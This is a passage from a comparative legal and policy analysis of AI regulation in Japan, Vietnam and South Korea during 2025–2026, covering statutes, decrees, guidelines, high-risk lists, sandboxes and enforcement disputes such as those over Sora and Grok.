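- run a system for managing risks throughout the AI's life, with management involved;
- explain, within reasonable limits, where training data and outputs come from, and tell users how to use the product properly;
- guard against criminal misuse, false output, discrimination and deepfakes;
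- plan in advance how to keep services running after a failure;
- keep talking to the owners of the data they use, and, if their AI has a significant social impact, work on ways to share the benefits with them.

The guideline expressly covers overseas companies. It gives the same five tasks to companies that train models and companies that build products on them. A start-up that sells a chatbot based on another company's model therefore has the same tasks as that company, scaled to its circumstances.

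National and local governments should lead by using AI themselves, teach the public about it, and be able to explain decisions that rely on it. Each ministry must appoint an AI governance officer. Citizens should obey the law when they use AI, check the source and accuracy of its output, and not use it for slander, discrimination or disinformation. The part on citizens is unusual among the five states, but it amounts to advice on good conduct.

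### One duty at three levels

Japan already had longer guidelines for companies. The economy and communications ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, merging three earlier documents, and issued version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that writes about AI, counts 42 pages of main text and 185 of annexes. The headquarters left these guidelines in place but told ministries to revise their own guidelines to fit its intent. Companies therefore find the general direction in the headquarters' short text and the working detail in the ministries' guidelines, neither of which is binding on them.

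The split between the Act and the guidelines is clearest on transparency. Article 3 of the Act makes transparency in developing and using AI a basic principle, because misuse could lead to crime, leaks of personal information or copyright infringement. The article does not specify who must disclose what to whom, such as whether a company that sells software for scoring job applicants must disclose anything to the applicants.

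Under the headquarters' guideline, the software company should tell its customers how the system works, what its limits are, which uses the company prohibits, how the company collects training data and how far customers can rely on the results. A footnote suggests that the company also warn against uses that could lead to unfair discrimination in hiring and provide a contact point for enquiries. If somebody asks about the training data, the company should answer as fully as it can. Even if the data is a trade secret, it should first consider the request sincerely.

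The business guidelines divide the work between three roles. The developer of the underlying model explains its technical characteristics and foreseeable risks to the software company. The software company, as provider, passes on what the employer needs to use the product properly. The employer, as business user, informs the people affected, here the applicants. This last step fills a gap in the headquarters' guideline, where the five tasks are for AI developers and providers and the employer appears mainly as someone to be warned.

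Each level adds detail but no legal force. If the software company tells its customers nothing, it has at most failed to cooperate under Article 7, and officials can advise it to do better. A rejected applicant gains no claim under the Act. The guidelines can become binding only by another route, for example if the employer writes them into its purchase contract.

Japan's draft guidance on intellectual property also includes no fines. In December 2025 the government released a draft "principle code" that would ask generative AI businesses to publish an overview of their training data and their policy on protecting rights. A company that does not follow a principle would have to explain why. This method, known as comply or explain, puts some pressure on companies to justify themselves in public. A government presentation in March 2026 still described the code as a draft.

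### Two Basic Plans in seven months

The cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan on 23 December 2025 and promised to revise it "in principle annually". It published a draft of the second on 19 June 2026 and adopted the final version on 14 July, less than seven months after the first. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) gives the rapid spread of AI agents as a reason for acting so soon. The main differences from the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) are these:

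| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Research under Article 16, guidelines, and an immediate doubling of staff at the AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models | Continuous review of existing rules, including the AI Promotion Act; a central collection of information on incidents and evaluations; advice services for people harmed by AI |
| Frontier models | No separate measures | Evaluation of frontier models for threats to national security; use of such models to find weaknesses in government systems |
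| AI agents | A promising technology to introduce in many fields | Also a source of chain failures, unclear responsibility and autonomous cyberattacks; rules for agents in public administration; safety guidelines |

The most important change is the commitment to review the Act itself, barely a year after the Diet passed it. The government now calls its approach "responsible agile governance", which combines legal rules with technical controls built into AI systems and better management inside organisations. The first plan treated AI agents almost entirely as an opportunity. The second also requires ministries to examine who should be responsible when an agent causes damage and how much people should supervise its work.

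The safety institute's tasks grew, but its staffing target became vaguer. The first plan compared it with its British counterpart, which has about 200 staff, while the second calls for recruiting technical experts but gives no number. The second plan also sets no compute threshold and does not require developers to test frontier models, report incidents or give the institute access, duties that only a statute could impose.

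The business guidelines changed in the same direction. An update added a definition of AI agents centred on the pursuit of a specific goal. The update appears in the Digital Agency's *我が国及び諸外国における生成AIに係る動向*, a March 2026 presentation on generative AI policy. Companies therefore had official advice on agents before the cabinet adopted its second plan.

### Can the government name a company?

Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* reports that under Article 16 the government may give guidance to a business that violates its obligations and, if necessary, disclose the business's name. The Act provides for guidance but does not mention disclosing names. It also lets the government advise any business on the basis of its research, whether or not the business has violated an obligation.

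The claim about naming businesses probably dates from the drafting of the bill. In January 2025 officials told Jiji that the bill would let the government disclose the names of businesses that used AI for crimes or human rights violations. The Act as passed does not expressly grant that power and provides only for guidance, advice, information and "other necessary measures".

The government could argue that those last words are enough. They would easily cover a public warning that names a dangerous app, since its purpose would be to protect users. Naming a company to punish it for ignoring advice would be much harder to defend, given the ban on treating companies badly for declining administrative guidance.

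### First uses of Article 16

The government began research under Article 16 before the headquarters had met. One of its first two surveys, which the Cabinet Office presented in September 2025, examined apps that make sexual deepfakes. Of about 50 web apps reported to produce such images, only a few still could, because the cloud companies hosting the others had suspended them or warned their operators to disable the function. But officials also found at least 10,000 downloadable image and video generators, some of which could make sexual deepfakes. Nobody can switch these off once they are on a user's computer, and instructions for using them were circulating that secondary school pupils could follow.

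The second survey covered AI in hiring and staff appraisal. Among job seekers in their early twenties, 22 per cent had done an AI interview. Only 11 per cent of Japanese companies used AI in appraisals, compared with 90 per cent in the United States. The survey found no major problems, but it relied on interviews with a few leading developers and corporate users. Officials acknowledged that newer suppliers might be paying less attention to fairness. In both cases the government promised to keep monitoring and consider further measures.

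### Sora and Grok

The first public dispute with a foreign developer began a few weeks later. OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, on 30 September 2025, and users quickly filled it with videos of Japanese anime characters. On 6 October, the Cabinet Office asked the company to prevent copyright infringement, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). The Japan Times (2025) reported that the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, wanted OpenAI to seek permission from rights holders in advance instead of expecting them to opt out. Taira also asked for a way to pay rights holders and to delete content on request.

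The request was informal and came through the government's intellectual property office. Heise online's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos* noted that it had no legal basis. The AI Promotion Act served as a threat. According to The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2*, Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawmaker from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, suggested that the government could invoke Article 16 if violations continued.

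OpenAI made partial concessions. It planned an opt-out system for rights holders, more transparency about training data and stronger filters, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister of State for Intellectual Property Strategy released statement on OpenAI's Sora2*. It is hard to credit Tokyo with all of this, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had responded publicly on 4 October, two days before the request, and American rights holders were complaining too.

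Japanese publishers and studios were not satisfied, and on 27 October their anti-piracy association, CODA, asked OpenAI not to train on its members' works without permission. CODA's *OpenAI 社に「Sora 2」の運用に関する要望書を提出* (2025) argues that Japanese law requires prior consent and does not excuse infringement because owners can object later. CODA is an interested party, and the law does not clearly support its position on training. Since 2019 the Copyright Act has allowed copying for data analysis unless it unreasonably harms the owner's interests. CODA's argument is much stronger for videos that reproduce a recognisable character.

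The Act played a larger part in the second dispute. Around the turn of the year, users of Grok, the AI service on Elon Musk's platform X, created many fake sexual images of real people. On 16 January 2026 Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, announced that the Cabinet Office had asked X for immediate improvements. Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reported that the company had not yet replied and that Onoda was ready to consider every option, including legal measures. The Cabinet Office had also sent X written questions. It might issue guidance under the AI Promotion Act if nothing improved, according to a Kyodo report carried by Bernama.

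In both disputes, officials made a request, a minister announced it, and the government mentioned formal guidance or new legislation as a possible next step. Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026) observed that without penalties the government is largely limited to investigating and issuing guidance. A large company still has reasons to respond, since it wants customers in Japan and would prefer the Diet not to legislate. But when a company stays silent, as X did, officials can do little at first.

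### The regulatory sandbox

Japan has had a regulatory sandbox for new technologies and business models in general since 2018, and the Industrial Competitiveness Enhancement Act has given it a permanent legal basis since 2021. A company takes its idea to a single government contact point, then submits a trial plan to the ministers responsible for its industry and for the rules in question. The ministers consult a committee of outside experts. If they approve the plan, the company runs the trial for a limited time with consenting participants and reports the results. The ministries then use the data to decide whether to change the rules.

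The sandbox usually does not exempt anyone from the law. The company keeps the trial within existing rules by limiting its place, length or participants, and a separate scheme deals with exemptions. Electric scooter operators used both schemes, first testing on university campuses in 2019 and later obtaining exemptions for public roads. Amended traffic rules opened public roads to the scooters generally in July 2023.

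The AI Promotion Act does not mention the sandbox and, like its South Korean counterpart, contains little that a company would need relief from. Each of the two Basic Plans mentions the sandbox once, as a way to attract AI companies to Japan.

### Whether existing laws and reputation are enough

The case for Japan's approach starts with the laws it already had. In their 2024 survey *AIのリスクと国内法令の適用関係*, Fujii, Tsunoda and colleagues, lawyers at Nishimura & Asahi, found that existing statutes could address many AI risks in copyright, privacy, misinformation, national security and competition. They also noted wide agreement that some new measures might be necessary.

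Regulators can enforce those statutes. In July 2026 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications acted against five companies, including Google and X Corp., for failing to publish information required by the law on online platforms. Its *Recommendations, etc. Concerning Violations of the Publication Obligations Stipulated in Article 28* (2026) cites specific powers to make recommendations and collect reports. A company that ignores a recommendation can receive an order, and disobeying the order is an offence. The AI Promotion Act provides for neither such orders nor such an offence.

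Privacy law is also acquiring binding rules for AI. Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues (2026), in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成 AI*, noted that the April 2026 amendment bill did not name generative AI but would affect how companies collect training data, develop models and use contractors. The Diet has since passed it. Companies will be able to share personal data without consent if the recipient uses it solely for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics, and they will face penalties if they break the conditions. The law leaves the detailed rules to the data protection commission, which still had to write them as of July.

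Reputation and the government's purchasing power add to the pressure. The government's AI platform serves 180,000 officials, so suppliers have a commercial reason to meet official expectations. Hogan Lovells advises overseas companies that legal risk in Japan arises largely from expectations shaped by government use, non-binding guidance and the safety institute's evaluations. International reporting works similarly, though on a small scale. By December 2025, 24 organisations had submitted reports under the Hiroshima AI Process, the voluntary framework for advanced AI that Japan launched with the G7 in 2023.

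One argument against a law without penalties is that fraudsters and anonymous developers of deepfake programs have no reputation to lose, so they will ignore requests from the Cabinet Office. A project team of the Liberal Democratic Party reported in May 2026 that police had recorded 9,538 cases of investment fraud through social media in 2025, with losses of 127.5 billion yen (about US$850 million), both up by roughly half in a year. The team was writing about deepfake advertisements, some of which had used the likeness of the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, but the figures include frauds that involved no AI. Fraud is already a crime, so a penalty in the AI law would not deter fraudsters much. Requiring AI companies to make their output traceable might help investigators more, but the guideline leaves that to each company's judgement.

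The more serious gap is in the rules for frontier models. Copyright, privacy and platform laws cover cases where someone's rights are already at stake, or particular kinds of content and data. They do not require developers to check before release whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. In its second plan, the government describes autonomous cyberattacks as a national security risk and asks the safety institute to evaluate the most capable models. Most of those models belong to foreign companies, and Japanese law does not require the companies to let the institute test them.

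## Vietnam, December 2025 to December 2026: a law in force before its decrees

Unlike Japan's cabinet, Vietnam's government can turn its AI law into specific obligations for companies, because 18 of the law's 35 articles require it to write the details. The National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence, No. 134/2025/QH15, on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. The main decree came two months later, and the list of high-risk systems took effect in mid-August. By early December the government had apparently not set any fines for breaking the law.

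### Three tiers and self-classification

The law sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. In LuatVietnam's English translation, *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), a high-risk system could significantly damage life, health, the rights and interests of people or organisations, the public interest or national security. A medium-risk system could confuse, influence or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or its output. Every other system is low-risk.

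The provider, meaning whoever puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, chooses its risk tier before launch. For a medium-risk or high-risk system, the provider must prepare a dossier supporting its choice and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through the official AI portal. A provider that cannot decide may send its technical documents to the ministry and ask for guidance. If officials later find the classification wrong or dishonest, they can demand a new one or suspend the system.

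The medium tier probably affects many more companies than the high tier, since it should cover most customer service chatbots and image generators. Its definition is slightly circular, because it depends on whether users could be confused about dealing with AI, and the law also requires providers to make sure that users know. On a literal reading, a well-labelled chatbot would be low-risk, and its provider would not have to notify anyone. It is more sensible to read the law as classifying the chatbot as if it had no label.

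High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before launch to check that they meet the law's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human supervision. A registered or recognised outside body must assess the systems on a list set by the prime minister. Providers of other high-risk systems may do the assessment themselves or hire such a body.

The law also places duties on deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use AI in their work, such as an employer that screens applicants with purchased software. If a high-risk system causes damage, the deployer must pay compensation even if it followed every rule. The only exceptions are when the victim caused the damage entirely and deliberately, or when it resulted from force majeure or an emergency. The deployer can then recover the money from the provider or developer if they have agreed to this.

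Companies whose systems were already running on 1 March 2026 have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. New systems get no extra time, so a company that launched a chatbot in the first week of March had to comply at once, before the government had written most of the details.

### What the law left to later rules

| Article | What the law settles | What it leaves open, and to whom |
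|---|---|---|
| 6 | AI in essential sectors needs stricter control | Government and ministries: safety requirements for each sector |
| 8, 10 | Providers notify the ministry before launch | Government: how the portal works, the procedure, technical guidelines on classification |
| 9 | Three tiers and broad criteria | Government: detailed criteria |
| 11 | Machine-readable marks on AI-made audio, images and video; visible labels on deepfakes | Government: the format of marks, notices and labels |
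| 12 | Companies fix or suspend a system after a serious incident and report it | Government: reporting rules |
| 13 | Conformity assessment before use | Prime minister: the list of high-risk systems, including those that need outside certification. Government: other details |
| 14 | Duties of providers, deployers and users of high-risk systems | Government: details |
| 21 | Sandbox results may justify lighter duties | Government: details |
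| 27 | Public bodies assess the impact of some of their AI systems | Government: contents and procedure |
| 29 | Violators face administrative or criminal penalties | Government: administrative penalties |
| 16–18, 20, 22, 24, 25 | Support for infrastructure, data, companies and a national fund | Government: details. Prime minister: a list of datasets, and a list of applications that must run on national infrastructure |

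The prime minister also issues the national AI strategy and a training programme, and the science minister writes an ethics framework.

Some parts of the law applied without further rules. Since 1 March 2026 the law has banned using fake people or events to deceive others systematically and cause serious harm, and has required chatbot providers to design their products so that users know what they are talking to. Other duties were still undefined. Providers must mark their audio, images and video "as prescribed by the Government", but the government prescribed nothing until May.

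The missing details arrived in stages:

| Date in 2026 | New instrument | What a provider could now learn | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The law | Definitions, banned uses and general duties | Detailed criteria, dossier contents, marks, incident deadlines |
| 1 May | Decree 142 | All four of those | The high-risk list and the portal |
| 30 June | Decision 33 | Which systems are high-risk and how to assess them | The portal |
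| 28 August | The portal | Where to notify and report | Fines |

### Two months without a decree

In March, companies could prepare using a draft decree that the government had put out for consultation on 9 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam* (2026), though its terms could still change. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) reports that the final version gave companies more time to report incidents than the draft had.

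Vietnam's law on legal documents required the decree implementing the AI law to take effect together with it, but the decree came 61 days late, without legal consequence. The government had been quicker with the earlier Law on Digital Technology Industry, signing its implementing decree on 31 December 2025, one day before the law took effect (LuatVietnam, *Decree 353/2025/ND-CP measures to implement Law on Digital Technology Industry*, 2025).

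Vietnamese officials may not use guidance to fill gaps in a statute, so the ministry could only answer individual providers who asked how to classify their systems. That procedure works better for a company with a lawyer and a finished technical file than for a start-up still deciding what to build.

The government signed Decree 142/2026 on 30 April and brought it into force on 1 May, both public holidays in Vietnam. It presumably used its fast-track procedure to skip the usual 45-day wait. According to MLex, the government released the final text on 7 May. Unless companies obtained a copy earlier, the decree bound them for nearly a week before they could read it.

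### Decree 142

The decree has 8 chapters and 46 articles, according to VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026), and covers most of the subjects the law left open, from risk tiers to vouchers for small companies. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) describes how the decree works for a provider.

A provider decides whether a system is high-risk based on the harm it could do, the sector where it is used, and either the number of people affected or its connection to critical infrastructure. The decree excludes certain systems from the upper tiers, including internal tools, office software, technical editing, some back-end processing, and AI in games, films and art. Lao Dong's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* adds that the decree does not classify a model unless it is part of a system. A company that only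 trains a model therefore has nothing to classify until someone builds a system with it.

The dossier describes the system's purpose, setting, users, main input data and safeguards. It does not have to contain source code, model parameters or raw training data. A provider that has already assessed the system's effects under data protection law may use that assessment instead, or build it into the dossier. Notification is a declaration by the provider, and the portal issues an identification code automatically. Unlike chatbot providers in China, those in Vietnam do not have to wait for approval.

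Companies must report urgent incidents within 72 hours and other serious ones within five working days, then follow up within 15 days. These deadlines apply to every tier. Serious incidents include those involving death, serious harm to health, significant property damage, serious infringement of rights or disruption to essential or public services.

The decree's labelling rules require providers to embed technical marks, such as metadata or digital signatures, that software can read. Deployers must tell the public when content could mislead people about whether it is real, but according to MLex they may choose how to display the notice.

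The decree did not settle whether an outside body would have to certify medical or financial AI, the question that mattered most to its makers. It ties the high-risk tier to a list from the prime minister, which officials were still preparing. Atsumi & Sakai's *Key Highlights of the Decree Implementing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* told clients in late May to expect the list in the third quarter. A maker of surgical robots could read the criteria and be almost sure of its tier, but it could not budget for certification or book an assessor without knowing whether certification would be required.

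### The 46 high-risk systems

Deputy Prime Minister Hồ Quốc Dũng signed Decision 33/2026, which lists high-risk AI systems, on 30 June, and it took effect on 15 August. According to *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026), an article in the government newspaper Báo Chính phủ, each entry on the list must meet the definition in Article 9 of the law and the criteria in Article 8 of the decree, and must not fall under the decree's exclusions.

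The entries are very uneven. The counts and descriptions below come from Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) and Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026).

| Sector | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | Vehicle control without human oversight; air traffic management |
| Ethnic and religious affairs | 7 | Ranking applications for policy benefits |
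| Education | 3 | Automatic examination and ranking of learners |
| Healthcare | 2 | Surgical robots that act without staff confirming each relevant change |
| Banking | 2 | High-value transactions without human approval |
| Court proceedings | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases |

Officials divided transport finely, with separate entries for particular kinds of equipment, while a single banking entry covers automated lending by every bank in the country. Transport's 31 entries, about two-thirds of the list, therefore do not mean that transport accounts for two-thirds of the danger.

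Vietnam's list has no entry for employment, whereas South Korea's list of high-impact fields includes software that recommends which job applicants to interview. Neither healthcare entry on Vietnam's list covers software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor, although Article 6 of the law singles out healthcare for stricter management. General-purpose chatbots are not listed either. Providers of such products need no conformity assessment, but they may still be in the medium tier and have to prepare a dossier and a notification.

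Many entries in the high-risk tier apply only where no person checks the system's decision, so a company can often leave the tier by adding a human approval step. The drafters probably wanted this, since the law requires human control throughout. But it also gives companies a reason to hire someone who approves decisions with little review.

### A lending tool, from definition to deadline

If a bank in Hanoi buys software that decides on small consumer loans, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

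In March 2026 the provider had to judge from Article 9 alone whether its product could significantly damage somebody's rights and legitimate interests. It could argue either way. Wrongly refusing a loan may hurt a family that needs the money, but nobody has a right to a loan from a particular bank.

In May, Decree 142 gave more guidance on whether loan-scoring software is high-risk, but the guidance was mixed. A tool that judges hundreds of thousands of applicants affects many people, which suggests high risk. But the decree excludes some internal and back-end systems, which may include scoring software that borrowers never see.

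According to Rahmat Lim & Partners, the high-risk list in Decision 33 covers AI for credit scoring and automated decisions on granting credit or paying out loans "without independent approval by credit officers". Software is therefore not on the list if a credit officer independently approves each loan. Confirming 300 scores a day without opening a file probably does not count as independent approval, but under this wording inspectors must decide how much review is enough.

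If the bank lets the software decide, the provider must compile the dossier, notify the ministry, run a risk management system, keep technical documents and logs, and ensure that people can intervene. It must also pass a conformity assessment by whichever route Decision 33 assigns to this entry, either outside certification or the provider's own choice of assessor. The bank must supervise the software and report serious incidents, and it is liable for damage the software causes even if the bank has done everything correctly. If a credit officer made the decision instead, neither the paperwork nor this strict liability would apply.

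The deadline depends on the launch date:

| Launch | Deadline for the lending tool |
|---|---|
| Before 1 March 2026 | 1 September 2027 |
| 1 March to 14 August 2026 | 1 September 2027 |
| 15 August 2026 to mid-February 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Later | Before launch |

Only the first and last rows come directly from the law. Decision 33 added the middle two, which helped companies that had launched high-risk systems while the list was missing. Oddly, this gives a bank that switched on its software on 14 August 2026 over a year to comply, while a bank that did so a day later has six and a half months. Viet Nam News describes the cut-off for existing systems as 30 June, the date of issue. That would shorten the deadline for systems launched in July and early August, so a careful company with such a system would plan for March 2027.

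The extra time has a weak legal basis. A prime minister's decision ranks below a statute, and the law requires assessment before launch, exempting only systems that were running before 1 March 2026. Regulators are unlikely to act against companies that relied on the decision. But someone who is refused a loan and sues the bank could still argue that the software was unlawful from the start.

### The portal

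The law has required providers to notify the ministry through the portal since 1 March, but the ministry opened the portal only on 28 August, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026). The portal accepts notifications, sandbox applications and incident reports, and publishes assessment results and penalties.

For almost six months, a provider that launched a medium-risk chatbot could not notify the ministry in the way the law required. Decree 142 contains transitional provisions for this period, but Tilleke & Gibbins observed on 5 June that officials had not announced any formal alternative for submitting documents. Decision 33 gives extra time only to systems on the high-risk list. A provider that wanted to comply could only complete its dossier, keep it on file and notify the ministry once the portal opened.

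### The sandbox

Article 21 of Vietnam's AI law lets authorities use the results of a sandbox trial to recognise a conformity assessment, or to reduce, adjust or waive a participant's obligations under the law. Decree 142 adds the procedure, which has three levels of testing. Participation is voluntary (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

Trần Anh Tú, deputy director of the ministry's department for digital technology and AI, explained the rules at a press conference, as Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) reported on 2 October. Organisations and individuals may apply if they meet the conditions in Article 24 of the decree. Depending on the case, a provincial People's Committee, a ministry or the Ministry of Public Security examines the application and issues a certificate. The certificate sets the trial's purpose, place, length and scale, its safety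 and data protection requirements, and the circumstances in which the authority may stop it. It also lists the legal requirements that the authority waives or relaxes.

Beyond the AI law, Articles 22 and 23 of the Law on Science, Technology and Innovation govern exemptions from civil, criminal and administrative liability that arises during testing. Singapore's assurance sandbox offers no comparable protection. But participants must keep to the approved scope and conditions, and Tú stressed that the certificate gives no right to deploy the system after the trial. A hospital that successfully tested a surgical robot would still need the ordinary conformity assessment, unless the authority agreed to count the trial towards it.

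It is unclear whether foreign systems qualify for the sandbox. The law applies to foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in Vietnam, and Article 21 contains no nationality condition. But Tú was discussing a framework for domestic businesses, and described the decree's conditions as applying to "domestic generative AI models". If the decree uses the same wording, a foreign developer cannot enter its own generative model, though the restriction might not affect other kinds of AI, such as driving software. It is also unclear whether a model trained abroad and adapted by a Vietnamese company counts as domestic. A foreign developer should get a written answer from the approving authority before relying on the sandbox.

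Decree 353/2025, which the government signed on 31 December 2025, provides a more general sandbox for digital technology products. Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* treats it as applying alongside the AI rules.

### What survives of the earlier law

That decree implements the Law on Digital Technology Industry, No. 71/2025/QH15, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and regulated AI in its Chapter IV. Lawyers disagree about whether those provisions are still in force. The American law firm Morrison Foerster still describes the statute in its legal tracker as containing frameworks for AI and semiconductors.

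Article 33 of the AI law contradicts that description. It annuls the whole of Chapter IV of the older law, along with four provisions elsewhere in it: clause 9 of Article 3, clause 7 of Article 4, clause 6 of Article 12 and one point in Article 34. Article 33 has no starting date of its own, so it took effect with the rest of the AI law on 1 March 2026, ending Vietnam's first statutory rules for AI after exactly two months.

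The rest of the older law remains in force, including its rules on semiconductors and digital assets and its industry incentives. Because AI is also a digital technology, the law can still apply to an AI company that builds a data centre or applies for a subsidy. But older summaries of the law's AI tiers or duties no longer describe what the company must do.

### Whom does Decree 401 punish?

The distinction between the two laws matters for fines. The government signed Decree 401/2026 on 4 November 2026, and it takes effect on 22 December. Báo Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) describes its subject as violations in the digital technology industry, with maximum fines of 100 million dong for individuals and 200 million (about US$7,600) for organisations. Thái Hà (2026), in *Tất cả người dân trên cả nước chú ý quy định*, lists the main groups of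 offences:

| Offence | Fine for an organisation, in million dong |
|---|---|
| Failing to supply or connect data to the industry's database | 10–60 |
| Obstructing lawful research or production, or helping others to commit banned acts | 90–140 |
| False documents to register a start-up project | 90–140 |
| Using digital products or services to commit banned acts, where no other rules apply | 140–170 |
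| False documents to obtain incentives for major projects, including large AI data centres | 150–200 |
| Abusing the industry to harm national security, people's rights or health | 170–200 |

None of these is a duty under the AI law. A provider that launches a high-risk system without an assessment, ignores the portal or conceals a serious incident does not commit any of the listed offences by doing so. AI appears by name only in the provision on data centres, where the offence is lying to obtain public support. *Làm giả hồ sơ để hưởng ưu đãi công nghệ số* (Hạ Chi, 2026) also presents false applications for incentives as the main target.

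The decree therefore punishes breaches of the Law on Digital Technology Industry, but it could still affect AI users indirectly. Somebody who uses AI software for an act that the older law bans could receive a fine, because the software is a digital product. The fine would be for the act itself and would be the same if the person had used ordinary software.

Article 29 of the AI law requires the government to specify administrative penalties for AI violations, and Decree 401 does not appear to do this. Vietnamese officials may impose administrative penalties only for acts that legislation defines as violations, so for now they have no obvious basis for fining a company that breaks only the AI law. They can still suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, demand a new classification, or impose fines under other laws, such as those on personal data. Courts can also order compensation.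 The lack of penalty rules has an effect similar to the grace period for fines that South Korea's ministry announced.

### Reactions to the staged approach

When the law took effect, Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng, the science and technology minister, defended it as a way to open a path for development while managing risks. Hạo Thiên's *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect, businesses are more proactive in implementation* quotes him as rejecting the idea that AI could "develop freely outside the legal framework". On that view, a law with gaps is better than no law. Decision 367, described in VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund*, set a timetable for carrying out the law, divided the work between ministries and planned a national AI fund for 2026 and 2027. The plan called for "synchronous" implementation, but this did not happen, particularly with the portal.

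The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins called Decree 142 a significant step and approved of its attempts to avoid classifying too many systems as risky and to keep companies from filing the same documents twice. In June it criticized the lack of a high-risk list, a portal and guidance on how to carry out a conformity assessment. The list and the portal came within three months. The guidance still seems to be missing, and without it a provider that assesses its own system must decide for itself how much testing is enough. The firm also found the decree unclear on how far the local presence requirement reaches foreign companies that serve Vietnam from abroad.

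Companies have left less of a public record. The headline of Hạo Thiên's article describes businesses as becoming more proactive, but the article appeared in the law's first days, when companies had few details to act on.

Staging has caused very little difficulty for the owners of older systems, since their deadlines fall in 2027 and they now have most of the rules. The uncertainty fell on companies that launched something new in the spring and summer of 2026, presumably including many of the start-ups that the law is meant to support. They also risked little, because nobody could fine them.

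That will become harder to defend on 1 March 2027, when the first transition period ends. A decree usually takes effect 45 days after signing, so the government would have to sign one on AI fines by 15 January for it to apply on that date. Otherwise it could use the fast track again, and companies might get the rule on the day it takes effect, as they have before.

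## South Korea in 2026: the first year of the law in operation

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect together in January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT published five final guidelines the same month. Companies therefore had detailed rules from the start, unlike companies in Vietnam. This makes South Korea the best test among the five states of whether implementing rules can make a general statute usable. Eight months later, companies were still asking how to label AI output and which systems count as high-impact, although the ministry had written a guideline on each question. Part of the confusion comes from definitions in the Act, which guidelines cannot change.

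### Five guidelines and two unfinished notices

Each guideline explains one of the five articles that leave the detail of companies' duties to later rules.

| Guideline | Article | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 31 | Who must notify users and label output, and how |
| Safety | 32 | Counting the computation used in training, and managing the risks of the largest models |
| Identifying high-impact AI | 33 | Criteria and examples for the listed fields |
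| Duties for high-impact AI | 34 | Risk plans, explanations, user protection, human supervision and documents |
| Impact assessment | 35 | How to assess effects on basic rights |

After four months of feedback, the ministry revised the transparency guideline more than its other guidelines, according to Chambers. The final version makes clear that the duties fall on companies that offer AI, not on their users. A film studio that makes a poster with somebody else's image generator is a user, so it does not have to label the poster under the Act. The guideline also allows more flexible labels for output that stays inside a service than for output that people download or share. A notice on an app's screen does not stay with a picture that someone downloads.

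The ministry has been much slower with its two notices, which it first drafted in September 2025. It published a draft notice on high-impact AI duties for comment in March 2026 and a draft notice on the safety of high-performance AI in July. By 29 October it had issued neither notice, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026). In December employers still listed the high-impact notice among the unsettled standards.

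The missing safety notice is a more serious legal problem than the missing high-impact notice. Article 32 leaves the method of complying and reporting to the safety notice, so companies with the largest models have had a duty since January but are still waiting for the rule that explains how to meet it. Few companies are affected, because the decree's three conditions exclude most models. The high-impact notice will only recommend measures, and the decree and a guideline already cover the same duties. Companies still want that notice because an investigator would probably start from the measures it recommends.

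### What the support desk figures show

The best public evidence of how companies are coping with the Act comes from its help desk, which had received 461 online consultations by late September (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'*, in the technology newspaper ETNews). Of these, 212 concerned the transparency duties and 117 concerned whether a system was high-impact, which together make up 71 per cent of the total.

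These numbers count questions rather than companies, and leave out any questions that reached the desk by other routes. Transparency applies to everyone who offers generative AI, so it would attract the most questions even if the guideline were excellent. By the end of March, weekly consultations had fallen to a third of their earlier level, according to a ZDNet Korea headline. That could mean that companies had found their answers, or had stopped worrying once they knew nobody would fine them for at least a year. Still, the figures show that the guidelines left plenty to ask about, and which subjects caused the most trouble.

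A survey of 101 start-ups is weaker evidence. Only two said that they had drawn up a plan and were preparing for the Act. The press still cites this 2 per cent figure, but it dates from a round table at the National Assembly in January 2026, around the time the Act took effect, so it does not measure how many start-ups were ready by the end of the year. It does suggest that a year of drafts and more than 70 consultations had hardly reached small companies.

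### Visible and invisible labels

The Act's labelling duty does not specify whether people must be able to see the label. Under the ministry's guideline, a company may use either a visible label or an invisible one that only software can read. If it uses an invisible label, it must also tell people at least once, in text or by voice, that AI made the output.

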